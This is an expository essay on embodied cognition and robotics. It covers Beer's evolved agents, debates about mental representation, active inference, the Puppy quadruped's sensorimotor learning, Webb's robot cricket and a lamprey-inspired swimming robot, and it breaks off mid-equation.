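Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, notes that Beer counted a decision as made only when the agent was irreversibly committed to one response. This happened shortly before the end of the trial, not when the object came into view. Clark finds the criterion odd, since people often make firm decisions and then change their minds. It is still useful because it marks the moment after which new evidence no longer matters.

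### What the agent responds to

For *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper for an MIT course, Paul Fitzpatrick re-evolved the agent from an earlier version of Beer's task. It became fully competent after several thousand generations of 100 networks each. He then changed circles into diamonds, and diamonds into circles, at different points in their fall. The agent responded to the new shape if the switch came early, but carried on as before if it came late, even with the object in full view.

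He also timed the decision by briefly disturbing one interneuron at a time. For three of the five, this had little effect at any moment. Disturbing either of the other two could make the agent treat a diamond as a circle, but only during a short period, which matched the one he had found by switching shapes.

The agent told circles from diamonds by their width rather than their shape. The circles were 30 units across and the diamonds had sides of 30 units, so a diamond was 30√2, or 42.4, units wide. When Fitzpatrick enlarged a circle to 42.4 units, the agent avoided it, and when he shrank a diamond to 30 units, the agent caught it. Every agent he evolved for this task relied on width in some way. He had only limited success in evolving one that could tell circles from diamonds of the same width.

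The agent Fitzpatrick analysed measured width by timing. Only two of its seven rays mattered for the discrimination. There was a gap between a circle crossing one ray and crossing the other, whereas a diamond's two crossings overlapped in time. By varying the gap artificially, Fitzpatrick could produce anything from full attraction to full avoidance. The agent's own movement helps create these crossings, and so turns width into a difference in time. This is a clear case of acting as part of perceiving, and an experimenter can check every step of it.

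It also shows how correlations in brain recordings can mislead. The activity of every interneuron correlated with the object's width, because every sensor feeds every interneuron. A researcher who looked only for correlations would have concluded that the whole network encodes width. The interventions showed that telling the shapes apart depended on two neurons, and only briefly. Many of the large differences in activity came later and were effects, not causes, of the agent's being near the object or far from it.

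Beer wrote that, in a real sense, the network "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". On Beer's account, the distinction arises only when this network, in its particular body, interacts with the world in which it evolved. The results support this, but they don't show that the agent can't be explained in terms of mechanisms and parts. Zednik points out that Beer's analysis is an ordinary mechanistic explanation. It divides the system into working parts, describes what each does, and shows how they fit together, and it is unusual only in treating the environment as one of those parts.

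### Comparing an object with one that has gone

The agent that catches circles can always look again at the object it is judging. Beer and Paul Williams set a harder task in a 2015 paper, *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents*. First, a cue object falls while the agent passively observes it. Then a probe object falls, and the agent must catch or avoid it depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the cue.

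They analysed the evolved agent twice. The information-theoretic analysis asked how much the state of each neuron reveals about the sizes of the objects at each moment. The standard measure is mutual information,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. If cues are large or small with equal probability, and a neuron is always active after a large cue and silent after a small one, the neuron carries one bit about the cue. If its activity is unrelated to the cue, it carries none. Beer and Williams could follow information about the two sizes as it spread through the network and came together in the decision.

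The dynamical analysis treated the sensory input at each instant as fixed and found the network's attractors, the states in which it would then settle. Early in the probe's fall there is only one attractor, so all trials head the same way. Later there are two, one for catching and one for avoiding, a change called a bifurcation. Because the input keeps changing, the network may never reach an attractor, but the bifurcation explains why nearby states begin to move apart.

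Both analyses are correct, since both follow from the same equations. Beer, in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, calls the two theories "mathematical lenses" and thinks it is a mistake to ask which approach to cognition is right. Hoffmann and Pfeifer agree in principle but note that information theory has so far had more success with real systems that have many variables, including brains.

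The agent that compares sizes poses a harder problem for opponents of representation. When the probe arrives, the agent can no longer sense the cue. It only watched the cue, so it could not have kept a record by moving to a different place. Some state of its neurons must therefore vary with the size of the absent object and affect what the agent does next, although nobody designed the agent to work this way. In symbols, if M is the agent's internal state, E the relevant fact about the world and S its current sensory input, then I(M;E|S) must be greater than zero, meaning that the internal state holds information about the world that the current sensory input does not supply.

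Another of Beer's evolved agents comes even closer to classical computation. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents that smelled food and had to open their mouths only when it was edible. The smell that signalled edible food changed without warning, so an agent had to adjust after a bad meal. The simplest successful networks had three neurons. Continuous equations governed the networks, but when the researchers plotted a network's state just after each smell and each meal, the points formed separate clusters. The moves between clusters followed the rules of a finite state machine, a standard device in computer science that steps between a small number of discrete states.

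### Tasks about absent and abstract things

Critics had argued from the start that Brooks chose easy problems. David Kirsh's reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), challenged the idea that about 97% of behaviour needs no representations. Kirsh accepted that control without concepts could go further than most people had thought, but listed activities that require information not in front of the agent, such as predicting what someone else will do, taking precautions against a danger still out of sight, following a new recipe, and working out how much paper a parcel needs.

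Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made the argument more exact in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, or requires the agent to respond to a property with no simple physical signature. Someone planning next summer's holiday cannot couple their behaviour to next summer, because no signal from it reaches them, so something present has to stand in for it. Valuable objects don't reflect light in any characteristic way, so a burglar who picks them out must treat very different inputs alike, and this seems to require an inner state that all those inputs produce.

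By this standard, the circle-catcher's task isn't representation-hungry. The object is present throughout the trial, and the agent's sensors can pick up differences between the two shapes. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about tasks such as planning a holiday. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, defend a more modest use for such models. Psychologists have traditionally expected certain behaviours to involve internal representations, and a single minimal model that produces such a behaviour without them is enough to show that the inference was unsafe.

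In his commentary on Beer, Clark imagines a child playing the circle-and-diamond task as a video game. She may make a wrong move, know at once that it is wrong, and be unable to stop herself. Nothing in Beer's agent corresponds to this, because the same small network does all the judging and acting, so its movements are the only evidence of what it has judged. Clark suspects that if an agent's judgements were separate from its actions, researchers would again find inner states that code for the shapes. He admits that this may look like changing the test after the agent has passed it. But the demand is reasonable, since knowing that one has just made a mistake is an ordinary part of human action.

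Lawrence Barsalou, one of the psychologists behind *Computational Grounded Cognition*, belongs to the movement but objects to reducing cognition to action. In his chapter in the 2016 forum volume, he argues that the processes between a stimulus and a response make human action possible. Two people who see the same cake may act differently because of their goals, what they feel and what they expect to happen if they eat it. A theory that included only the cake and the reaching would repeat behaviourism's mistake of leaving these processes out.

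The later history of Brooks's robots also favours the critics. In 1993 his group began work on Cog, a humanoid upper body that was supposed to develop from simple reflexes towards human-like abilities. When the project ended about a decade later, Cog could follow faces and reach for objects, but it was still far from its original goal. Brooks had more success with the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by iRobot, a company he co-founded. Early Roombas crossed rooms by bouncing off furniture and following walls, much as Allen might have done. In 2015 iRobot introduced a model that built a map as it went, so that it could clean a whole floor in orderly rows and resume where it had stopped to recharge. Nobody has proved that layers of reflexes cannot scale up, and adding layers by hand gets harder whatever they contain. But iRobot gave its cleaners maps because they had to deal with places they could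 not currently sense, as Kirsh's argument would suggest.

### Enactive replies

One reply is that some tasks only look representation-hungry. Navigation is the usual example of a skill that needs a map. In *Visuospatial navigation without distance, prediction, integration, or maps* (2024), simulated agents learned to reach a feeding patch in a square room from random starting positions and directions, without memory of where they had been. They could rely on the relative angles of the room's corners. When the visual input also included distance, some agents took optimal routes, still without a map. But the room had four distinct walls and no hidden parts, so the agents could always sense enough to find the patch. The result narrows the class of tasks that need a map, but it doesn't apply to Kirsh's examples.

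Enactive writers also point out that people often deal with absent things by putting something present in their place, as when they count on their fingers or write a list. Clark accepts that such props can represent a goal just as well as a brain state can. The enactive reply moves some representations out of the head but doesn't get rid of them.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, the best-known radical enactivists, have a more fundamental objection. They accept that internal states vary with things in the world, but deny that this gives the states content (something that could be true or false). The width of a tree ring, for example, varies with the rainfall of a past summer, but the ring is not a true or false statement about the weather. On this view, the agent that compares sizes carries a trace of the cue that guides its behaviour, and calling the trace a representation adds nothing to the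 explanation.

A much-discussed steam-engine part shows how far the disagreement depends on definitions. James Watt's governor has two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and close a valve, which slows the engine down again. If θ is the angle of the arms and ω the speed of the engine, then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt,

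where n is a gearing constant, g is gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinge. When the arms are steady, both derivatives are zero, and

cos θ = g/(l n²ω²),

so that the angle depends only on the speed. Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the angle nevertheless does not represent the speed. Away from this balance the angle lags behind, and arm and engine continuously affect each other in a way that he thought too subtle for the notion of one thing standing for another. William Bechtel replied that the angle *does* stand for the speed, because it varies with the speed and the valve makes use of that fact.

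Both men agreed about how the governor works. The philosopher William Ramsey therefore proposed the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls a part a representation to show that it does a recognisably representational job, and that calling it one explains something that a plain causal description would leave out. The governor's arm hardly passes, since the causal description is complete without the word "representation". The state that holds the cue's size has a better claim to be a representation, because it stands in for an object that is no longer there, and if it were wrong, the agent would make a particular, predictable mistake.

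De Pinedo and Noble prefer to stop looking for inner representations but still talk about knowledge and meaning, as properties of the agent and world together. They point out that a reader who had only Beer's equations, and not the phrase "catches circles and avoids diamonds", would struggle to see what the activity was for. This is a fair point about explanation, but it does not help decide what is inside the agent, so it does not answer Kirsh's examples.

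Froese (2008), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, attributes the limits of robots in Brooks's tradition to their having too little of a self rather than too few representations. On this account, a true agent would have to maintain its own existence and regulate its behaviour accordingly, which is close to Di Paolo's demand that a robot should have something at stake. Nobody has built such a robot and shown that it can handle tasks like planning a holiday, so this is more a research proposal than a reply to the critics.

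### Models that serve action

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, keeps internal models but gives them a different purpose. It grew out of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the error in its predictions. The brain can reduce this error either by changing its estimate of the world, which is perception, or by moving the body so that the input matches the prediction.

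A lizard warming itself gives a simple case. Let o be the temperature it senses, μ its internal estimate, and p the temperature that its model expects. With equal confidence in the senses and the model, the quantity to minimise is

F = ½[(o − μ)² + (μ − p)²].

Suppose the lizard's temperature is 34 degrees and the expected value in its model is 37. If the estimate starts at 37, F = 4.5. Perception alone can lower F only to 2.25, by moving the estimate to 35.5. If the lizard crawls into the sun until o reaches 37, the estimate can return to 37 and F falls to zero. The expected value is therefore a good guide to what the lizard should do, even though it described the lizard's initial state poorly.

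In the full theory F is the free energy,

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o),

where s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is the agent's current belief about it, and D measures how far this belief is from the best one that its model allows, given the observation o. Perception reduces D. Only action can change o and so reduce the remaining term, which is large when the observation is unexpected. When the agent plans, it also favours actions that should reduce its uncertainty, even if they bring no immediate benefit.

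An active-inference version of the circle-catcher would assign a probability to each shape and predict what its rays would register if it slid sideways under a circle or a diamond. It would then slide, because the result should show which shape is there. Catenacci Volpi, Quinton and Pezzulo built a related model in *How active perception and attractor dynamics shape perceptual categorization*. The model explores an object and counts each successful prediction of what an action will reveal as evidence for a category, until it settles into that category's attractor. It combines the kind of mathematics Beer used with predictions, which Beer's agent did not make.

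Scanning from side to side therefore does not show whether an agent has an internal model, but changing the task should. If the goal became catching diamonds, an agent with a model of both shapes would need only a new preference, whereas Beer's agent would have to evolve again.

Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, argues that such models should satisfy both camps. He accepts that cognition serves action but sees no reason to count that against representation, since a brain that regulates its body may need a model to do it. The action-oriented view rules out only a neutral copy of the world, made for its own sake. On Williams's account, the brain's models represent by resembling the structure of their targets, somewhat as a map does. They cover only what matters to the organism, and their purpose is success rather than accuracy.

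Some of Friston's collaborators disagree. In *A Tale of Two Densities* (2020), Maxwell Ramstead, Michael Kirchhoff and Friston himself argued that the generative model, which specifies how causes produce sensations, is a description of how the whole organism keeps itself in the states it needs, not something the brain contains and consults. They call this reading enactive. In the same year, Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg showed that the equations of a steam engine's Watt governor can be written as a case of active inference. No one thinks that a steam engine makes predictions, so fitting the mathematics to a system, including a brain, cannot show that the system contains a model.

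Better evidence would come from finding the supposed prediction inside the animal and interfering with it. The experiments on inhibitory cells in the mouse visual cortex are an early example. A radical enactivist can still refuse to call the expected visual flow a representation, but this is harder to justify once researchers know which cells carry the signal and what goes wrong when they disturb it.

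## A four-legged robot that learns what its movements do to its senses

The evolved agent that catches circles finds out how wide an object is by sliding back and forth beneath it. Two years before Beer published his analysis of this agent, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that all perception works somewhat like this. On their theory, a person perceives by using practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways sensations change with movement, and the brain does not need to build a picture of the scene.

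When someone turns their head while a radio is playing, the image on each retina changes almost completely, but the sound reaching the ears changes very little. If they shut their eyes, the image vanishes and the sound continues. Nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are much alike, which makes the difference between seeing and hearing puzzling. O'Regan and Noë explained it by proposing that the two senses follow different rules when the perceiver moves. Hoffmann and Pfeifer recount that O'Regan and Noë sketched a hierarchy of these rules, or contingencies, from modality-related ones, which depend on the sense organ, up to object-related ones, such as the way a coin's outline narrows to an ellipse when tilted while a marble's stays the same.

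Some of their evidence came from experiments around 1970 in which Paul Bach-y-Rita turned a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations on blind people's backs. Those who steered the camera themselves came to notice objects in front of them, whereas those who didn't felt only the vibrations. This fits the theory but, like the kitten experiment, shows at most that control is needed for *learning* to perceive.

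The theory is also hard to refute. O'Regan and Noë did not require a perceiver to be moving all the time, since someone who sits still and looks at a coin still knows how its outline would change. That is sensible, but it means a motionless person who sees perfectly well is no counterexample. (People who have permanently lost the ability to move are a harder case, which a later section takes up.)

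### Four things under one name

Hoffmann and Pfeifer think the idea is powerful, but they complain that the 2001 article left it too vague to express mathematically or build into a robot. In 2013, Thomas Buhrmann and colleagues tried to fix this by writing coupled equations like Beer's, with the agent's half split into body, internal state, motor activity and sensors. They found that "sensorimotor contingency" could mean four different things.

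When a person squeezes an avocado, the *sensorimotor environment* is the full set of relations between possible squeezes and the resulting pressure on the fingertips. It depends on the hand and the fruit, not the brain. The *sensorimotor habitat* is the part of this set that the person actually encounters, because their nervous system produces only some squeezes and adjusts them as the pressure changes. Some patterns within the habitat help with a task, such as a light press and release to distinguish a ripe avocado from a hard one. Buhrmann and colleagues call such a pattern *sensorimotor coordination*. A *sensorimotor strategy* also involves value, because the person prefers the patterns that give an answer quickly and don't bruise the fruit.

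The distinction matters for the argument about passive subjects. An experimenter could map the sensorimotor environment quite well by moving the person's hand. The other three depend on what the person's own nervous system does, so to study them the experimenter would have to let the person move the hand themselves.

### Measuring the flow from motors to sensors

Puppy is a four-legged running robot from Rolf Pfeifer's laboratory at the University of Zurich. It has a motor in each hip but none in its springy knees, which bend under load. Sensors measure the angle of each hip and knee and the pressure on each foot. Because the knees are unpowered, their angles depend on forces from the ground and the rest of the body. *From locomotion to cognition*, Hoffmann's own overview of the project, credits this partly passive design with helping the robot perceive, as well as saving energy and speeding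 up learning.

The robot first learned a repertoire of gaits. The researchers then asked how strongly each motor affected each sensor, using a measure called transfer entropy. For two signals X and Y it is

T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂[p(y′|y, x) / p(y′|y)],

where x and y are the present values of the two signals, y′ is the next value of Y, and the sum runs over all combinations. The fraction compares two predictions of y′, one that uses both signals and one that uses only Y's own past. If X adds nothing, the two are equal, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

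Suppose that a motor swings a leg forward or back at random, as if by tossing a coin, and that a sensor registers the direction a moment later, correctly nine times out of ten. The sensor's own past is useless for predicting its next value, so that prediction is right half the time. Knowing the motor command raises this to 90%. The transfer entropy from motor to sensor is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits.

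In the other direction it is zero, because the sensor has no effect on the coin.

If the motor instead alternates strictly between forward and back, as it would in a gait, the sensor is as accurate as before, but its last reading helps predict the next one, which will differ from it 82% of the time. The motor command therefore adds less information, and the transfer entropy drops to 0.21 bits. With a perfect sensor it would be zero, even though the motor causes every reading. Transfer entropy measures how much one signal improves the prediction of another, not how strongly one affects the other.

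### Body, gait and ground

Puppy has four motors and twelve sensors. The researchers calculated the transfer entropy from each of these sixteen channels to every other, which gave 240 values. They first sent the motors random commands to find the relations that come from the body alone. These relations are close to what Buhrmann and colleagues call the sensorimotor environment.

As expected, the strongest flow ran from each motor to the angle of its own hip, and weaker flows ran to the knee and foot of the same leg. Someone who had never seen the robot could therefore use these numbers alone to work out roughly which parts belonged together. The flows did not match the anatomy exactly, because the hind-leg motors also predicted the bending of the front knees, since a push from behind loads the front of the body.

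When Puppy ran with a coordinated gait, the pattern changed and the flows became larger. In a gait that turned the robot left, the right leg dominated, especially its knee. In a bounding gait that veered right, the motor commands mainly predicted signals from the hind knees and the left foot. Hoffmann and Pfeifer take the increase to show how much structure the pattern of commands puts into the sensory data. They may well be right, since strict repetition alone would tend to lower the values, as in the coin example. But because all the motors in a gait keep time with one another, it's hard to tell from a calculation that takes channels two at a time whether a knee bends because of one motor or another that always moves with it.

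The flow also depended on the ground. The first runs were on slippery plastic foil. On Styrofoam and then rubber, which grip better, the bounding robot's posture changed and its left foot met the ground at a different angle, so the flow to that foot's pressure sensor disappeared. The left hind leg could push off harder and its knee bent further, so the flow to the knee came to dominate. The overall flow fell because the robot moved less smoothly against the extra resistance.

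The gait had more influence than the ground, which only modulated the pattern the gait had set. *Experience Based Surface Discernment by a Quadruped Robot* (2007) reported a similar result from an earlier robot. A robotic dog walked on plywood, foam and two kinds of carpet with a gait tuned to each, and the signals from its leg joints depended on both gait and surface.

This puts Puppy in much the same position as von Holst and Mittelstaedt's fly. Most of the change in the robot's sensors comes from its own movements, and the rest carries information about the world. The two are hard to tell apart without knowing what the robot is doing.

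### Which ground is this?

A small invented table shows how bad the trouble can get. Suppose one of the knees bends by these amounts:

| Gait | Foil | Rubber |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding | 10° | 14° |
| Turning | 14° | 18° |

A reading of 14° could come from either ground. If all four combinations are equally common, a program given only the angle will be right 75% of the time, because 10° and 18° each occur on only one ground, but at 14° it has to guess. A program also given the gait will always be right.

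In *Using Sensorimotor Contingencies for Terrain Discrimination and Adaptive Walking Behavior*, Hoffmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) found the same effect in the real robot. They classified the ground from two-second stretches of running. A single program that used only sensor data pooled from all the gaits did significantly worse than separate programs for each gait. Accuracy rose further when the programs could use two stretches in a row, and again with three. Some gaits made the grounds easier to tell apart than others. The robot also used what it had learned to pick gaits that kept it stable.

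So knowing the action helps. How far this supports O'Regan and Noë is another matter, and the three improvements don't all count equally.

Knowing the gait helps because the gait varies. A robot that moves in only one way has no such ambiguity, and may do fairly well without information about its actions. According to a later study of rigidity-based surface recognition, Ojeda and Borenstein's four-wheeled robot identified six outdoor terrains with 82.7% accuracy from its inertial sensors, although they had only one data set for testing.

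The benefit of longer histories is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because more data nearly always helps. Hoffmann and Pfeifer say that the benefit "convincingly" bears out the theory's prediction that short sequences mostly reflect the body and that objects stand out only over longer interactions. But if a program is right 80% of the time about which of two grounds it is on, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three tries will be right 89.6% of the time, whether or not the tries involve action. One could separate the two explanations by shuffling the order of the stretches, which should lower accuracy if the sequence matters.

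I think the differences between gaits are the most interesting of the three results, at least as engineering, because gait affects what information reaches the sensors. If a gait doesn't produce different sensor readings on foil and rubber, processing those readings can't recover the difference.

### Does the robot perceive by acting?

*Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2025) uses findings like these to argue against the traditional view that the brain builds representations from sensory information. On that view, it argues, the representations should hold across different actions and depend only on the senses and on internal states of the brain. Puppy clearly does the opposite, since it has a separate program for each gait. But a copy of the motor command is itself an internal state of the brain, so a classical theorist can add it to the calculation as another input and keep the rest of the theory.

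Suppose we recorded Puppy's sensor readings and motor commands during a run and gave the recording to a desktop computer running the same program. The computer would identify the ground exactly as accurately as the robot would, though it has never moved. It needs data on what the legs were doing, but it doesn't need legs of its own. An enactivist could answer that the computer isn't perceiving anything, only sorting data that a moving body produced. If so, recognising the ground correctly is not enough for perception, and the accuracy figures can't show that perception consists in mastering contingencies.

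Engineers have applied the practical part of the idea without adopting the philosophy. *Terrain Classification for the Spot Quadrupedal Mobile Robot Using Only Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) describes a method for classifying the ground under a commercial four-legged robot, which can sink or slip on some types of terrain. The method uses only sensors of the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and speed, which changes in lighting don't affect as they would a camera.

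In *Nonvisual Classification of Ground-Condition by Artificial Proprioception* (2026), a walking robot also switches gait based on what it senses. When the program for its normal walk detects rough ground for long enough, the robot changes to an amoeba-inspired walk. Using data from a single step of that second walk, it classified the ground correctly 54% of the time with acceleration data alone, and 82% of the time when it also used eight pressure sensors. Its builders settled on ten steps as a workable number for classifying the ground.

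*Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties* (2025) goes further and treats the gait as part of the measuring instrument. It compares two gaits on a 12-kilogram robot, one called Crawl N' Sense, as ways to measure sand and an artificial crust with every step. This is a fairly pure case of active perception, because the robot moves in a particular way partly to find something out.

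### From grounds to objects and plans

Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel, who worked on the Puppy study, wanted the theory to cover more than the immediate effect of a movement. They defined a contingency as the probability of a future observation, given a sequence of actions and observations:

p(oₜ₊₁ | aₜ, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, …),

where a stands for an action and o for what the sensors then register. With a history of one step, this captures little more than how the sensors respond to the motors. Longer histories can capture objects. A robot that bumps into a wall and a robot that bumps into a cardboard box may feel the same jolt, but if they keep pushing, the box slides.

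A robot can also use these probabilities to plan. Once it has learned what tends to follow each action, it can chain the predictions together, compare where different sequences of actions would lead, and choose the one with the best outcome. In another study from the Zurich project, a simple wheeled robot hunted a second robot. To succeed, it had to plan several moves and predict where the other robot would go.

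This extends the theory towards the absent things that Kirsh and Clark said a robot without representations could not handle, but it does so by giving the robot something very like a forward model. *Grounding Perception* (2018) applies the theory to a robot that starts with no knowledge of its senses, and describes the robot as encoding contingencies internally as predictive models. Hoffmann's overview likewise describes Puppy as extracting "a primitive representation of its body". Hoffmann (2014), in *Minimally cognitive robotics*, considers the results from both representational and non-representational points of view, and they seem to fit either.

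### The trouble with learning from scratch

Longer histories give a robot many more combinations to learn about. With four possible actions and ten distinguishable sensor readings, there are 40 combinations at one step, 1,600 at two, 64,000 at three and over 100 million at five. The mathematician Jürgen Jost raised a general form of this problem in the volume from the Frankfurt forum. Sensory data have many dimensions, and an agent is unlikely to find the regularities in them unless it starts with some built-in structure.

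Even Puppy has too many possible states to learn one by one. If each of its sixteen channels could take only four values, there would be about 4.3 billion states. A robot that met a new one every hundredth of a second would need about sixteen months to meet them all, and it still would not have learned which states tend to follow which. The human eye has far more possible states, since it sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres.

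The researchers avoided this by looking at two channels at a time. With four values per channel, each transfer entropy needs a table of only 64 entries. But this method itself assumes that any connection will show up between two channels, which isn't always true. If a sensor registered only whether two randomly driven motors were moving in the same direction, neither motor alone would help predict the sensor's reading, and the analysis would find no connection.

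Olsson, Nehaniv and Polani came closer to starting from nothing, with a robot that had no built-in information about what its sensors measured or what its motors did. It moved at random, used the data to map how its sensors were related, and then learned how its actions changed their readings. But it too relied on general properties of its world, such as that movements mostly change sensory input smoothly.

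Some of the built-in structure that Jost's objection requires can be in the body, and none of it has to be an internal model of the world. Puppy's hips and knees can bend only in certain ways, and once it settles into a gait it repeats a small set of movements, so it meets a tiny fraction of those 4.3 billion states. An animal also has reflexes, and evolution has fitted its senses to its limbs. The objection is much more damaging to the idea that a naive learner can discover objects, space and its own body from raw signals alone.

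## Robots built to test theories of animal nerve circuits

In the early 1990s Barbara Webb, then a doctoral student in Edinburgh, began work on a robot cricket that could show that a theory about a real nervous system was wrong. Puppy could not do this because it was not a copy of any particular animal. The first version of the cricket had a body of Lego, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Phonotaxis in crickets and robots*.

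### Finding a singing cricket with four neurons

Male crickets sing by rubbing their wings together, and females can find them by sound alone. In the species *Gryllus bimaculatus*, the song has a pitch of about 4.7 kilohertz and comes in chirps of four syllables, each lasting about 20 milliseconds. The female has to recognise the song of her own species and locate its source. Webb and Harrison's *Phonotaxis in Crickets and Robots* describes a robot that did both with four simulated neurons, whereas the obvious theory is that one part of the cricket's brain identifies the song and another then steers her towards it.

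The cricket's ears help it locate the song. They are on its front legs, one or two centimetres apart, and the song has a wavelength of about seven centimetres, so the sound is almost equally loud at both. But air-filled tubes connect the ears, so sound reaches the outside of each eardrum directly and the inside by way of the other ear. The eardrum moves according to the difference between the two pressures.

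The robot had two microphones 18 millimetres apart. An electronic circuit delayed each microphone's signal by 53 microseconds and subtracted it from the other's. The distance is a quarter of the song's wavelength, and the delay is the time that sound takes to cover it. If the singer is at an angle θ to the left of straight ahead, the strengths of the two resulting signals, relative to the sound at either microphone, are

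left = 2 sin[45° × (1 + sin θ)] and right = 2 sin[45° × (1 − sin θ)].

For a singer straight ahead, both are 1.41. At 30° to the left they are 1.85 and 0.77, and directly to the left they are 2 and 0. The subtraction turns a tiny difference in arrival time into a large difference in loudness, but only near the right pitch. At twice the pitch, the 45° in each formula becomes 90°, and a sound from directly to one side produces no signal. Webb and Reeve report in *Robot Models of Cricket Auditory Behaviour* that when two songs of different pitch played at once, the robot was more likely to approach the one at 4.7 kilohertz, although it had no explicit filter for pitch.

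The circuit had four neurons, an auditory neuron and a motor neuron on each side. Each auditory neuron excited the motor neuron on its own side and weakened the connection between the two neurons on the other side. A louder sound made an auditory neuron fire sooner, so the one nearer the singer usually fired first and the robot turned that way.

The connections also weakened with use, so only the start of each syllable had much effect on the motor neuron, and the connection then needed a gap to recover. The motor neuron fired only after several syllable starts close together. If syllables came too fast, the connection had no gaps in which to recover, and if they came too slowly, the effect of one faded before the next arrived. The robot could therefore turn only towards a song with roughly the right rhythm, and it did so without first checking the rhythm.

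Webb's group tested the robot as biologists test crickets. A biologist may put a cricket on a treadmill that cancels its walking, so that it can turn towards a sound but never get closer. The group let their small wheeled robot turn only on the spot, and played it artificial songs that differed in the interval between the start of one syllable and the next, from 18 to 82 milliseconds. The robot followed the speaker at intervals from 26 to 58 milliseconds, most accurately between 34 and 50, and did not follow the fastest or slowest songs. Real crickets have a very similar preference.

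A calculation with made-up values shows where the upper limit comes from. Suppose each syllable adds 1 to the motor neuron's excitation, the excitation decays with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, and the neuron fires at 1.4. Four syllables at intervals of 58 milliseconds bring the excitation to 1.44, just enough to make the neuron fire. At intervals of 66 milliseconds, the excitation reaches only 1.36, so the neuron doesn't fire and the robot stays still.

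Some experiments on crickets had seemed to require a more complicated brain. In one, the song came from directly overhead, which gave no clue to direction, but the crickets still turned and changed speed as if tracking something. When the experimenters added a continuous tone from one side, the crickets turned away from it, towards the side where the song was clearer. Theorists had inferred that each half of the brain filters the sound for rhythm before the brain compares the two sides.

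The robot did the same without any such filter or comparison. It turned under the overhead speaker because its left and right circuits were not identical. The continuous tone then filled the gaps between syllables on its own side, which left only the far side with a usable rhythm. When two identical songs played from different directions, the robot headed for one of them rather than between them. If one was louder, it went to that one.

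### What real crickets did next

Webb and Harrison claimed only that the evidence so far did not require a circuit more complex than theirs, but James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig soon found evidence that did. If the side that fires first controls the turn, a cricket that hears the same sound from both sides should turn towards the side where it starts slightly earlier. When Poulet and Hedwig tested this, real crickets did not turn towards that side.

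More precise measurements showed that a cricket turns slightly towards every pulse of sound within about 50 milliseconds, too soon for it to have detected any rhythm. During a song with the right rhythm, it will even turn towards chirps with the wrong one. A slower process, taking two to five seconds, seems to recognise the song and adjust how strongly the cricket steers. So crickets probably do have a separate recogniser, although the robot had shown that the older experiments were not good evidence for one.

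Webb and Reeve gave a later robot a fast path from the ears to the motors and a gate that opened when slower neurons detected the right rhythm. The robot matched most of the results from crickets on a treadmill, but on an open floor it approached a speaker in smooth curves, whereas crickets walk in fairly straight stretches, pause, and turn sharply. This may be because crickets steer differently when they are free to approach the sound, or because of the way their legs turn the body. The robot also needed more room to turn than a cricket does.

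Crickets track sound better in the light, and some biologists had proposed that they simply add two tendencies to turn, one towards the sound and one from the optomotor reflex, which corrects unintended turns by following the movement of the scene. Webb and Harrison tested this idea on a larger robot with a motion-detecting chip, and it failed. Whenever the robot turned towards the speaker, the scene slid across the chip and the reflex turned the robot back, which is the same problem von Holst and Mittelstaedt had raised about the fly.

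They solved it by having each turn towards the sound switch off the reflex. To make the task harder, they ran the left motor 20% faster than the right, which would have driven the robot in a circle if uncorrected. Using hearing alone, the robot reached the speaker in about half of ten trials. With the reflex added, it did about as well as a robot without the fault. But the fly with the rotated head is evidence against a simple off switch, at least in flies, so the robot's success does not show that insects use the same solution.

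### A lamprey with its connections cut

The cricket robot rolled on wheels, so it could not be used to test how a nervous system produces movement. Physiologists argued about this for much of the twentieth century. Charles Sherrington thought that rhythmic movement came mainly from sensory feedback, with a leg or fin moving one way until a sensor triggered the movement back. Thomas Graham Brown thought that circuits in the central nervous system produced the rhythm by themselves. Opinion moved strongly towards Brown after researchers found circuits in the spinal cord, called central pattern generators, that keep producing coordinated rhythms when cut off from all sensory input.

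The lamprey, a primitive eel-like fish, has a chain of nerve circuits along its spinal cord. It swims by sending a wave of bending down its body, and each circuit drives the muscles near it. Lampreys also have cells that respond to the pressure of the water on their skin. In a living animal, it is hard to tell what these cells contribute to swimming because all the parts of the system affect one another.

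In *Emergence of robust self-organized undulatory swimming based on local hydrodynamic force sensing*, Thandiackal, Melo and colleagues (2021) used a swimming robot whose parts they could switch off one at a time. The robot, AgnathaX, has ten segments, motors that bend it from side to side, and force sensors along its flanks, according to EPFL's *Swimming robot gives fresh insight into locomotion and neuroscience*. A tracking system recorded how it swam in a pool.

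Each segment has an oscillator that stands for its part of the spinal cord. Yasui, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Multisensory feedback makes swimming circuits robust against spinal transection*, a follow-up with the same robot, give the equations. Leaving out a sense that the follow-up added, the phase φᵢ of oscillator i, meaning its position in its cycle, changes as

dφᵢ/dt = 2πf + σ_c[sin(φᵢ₋₁ − φᵢ − ψ) + sin(φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ + ψ)] + σ_p Fᵢ cos φᵢ.

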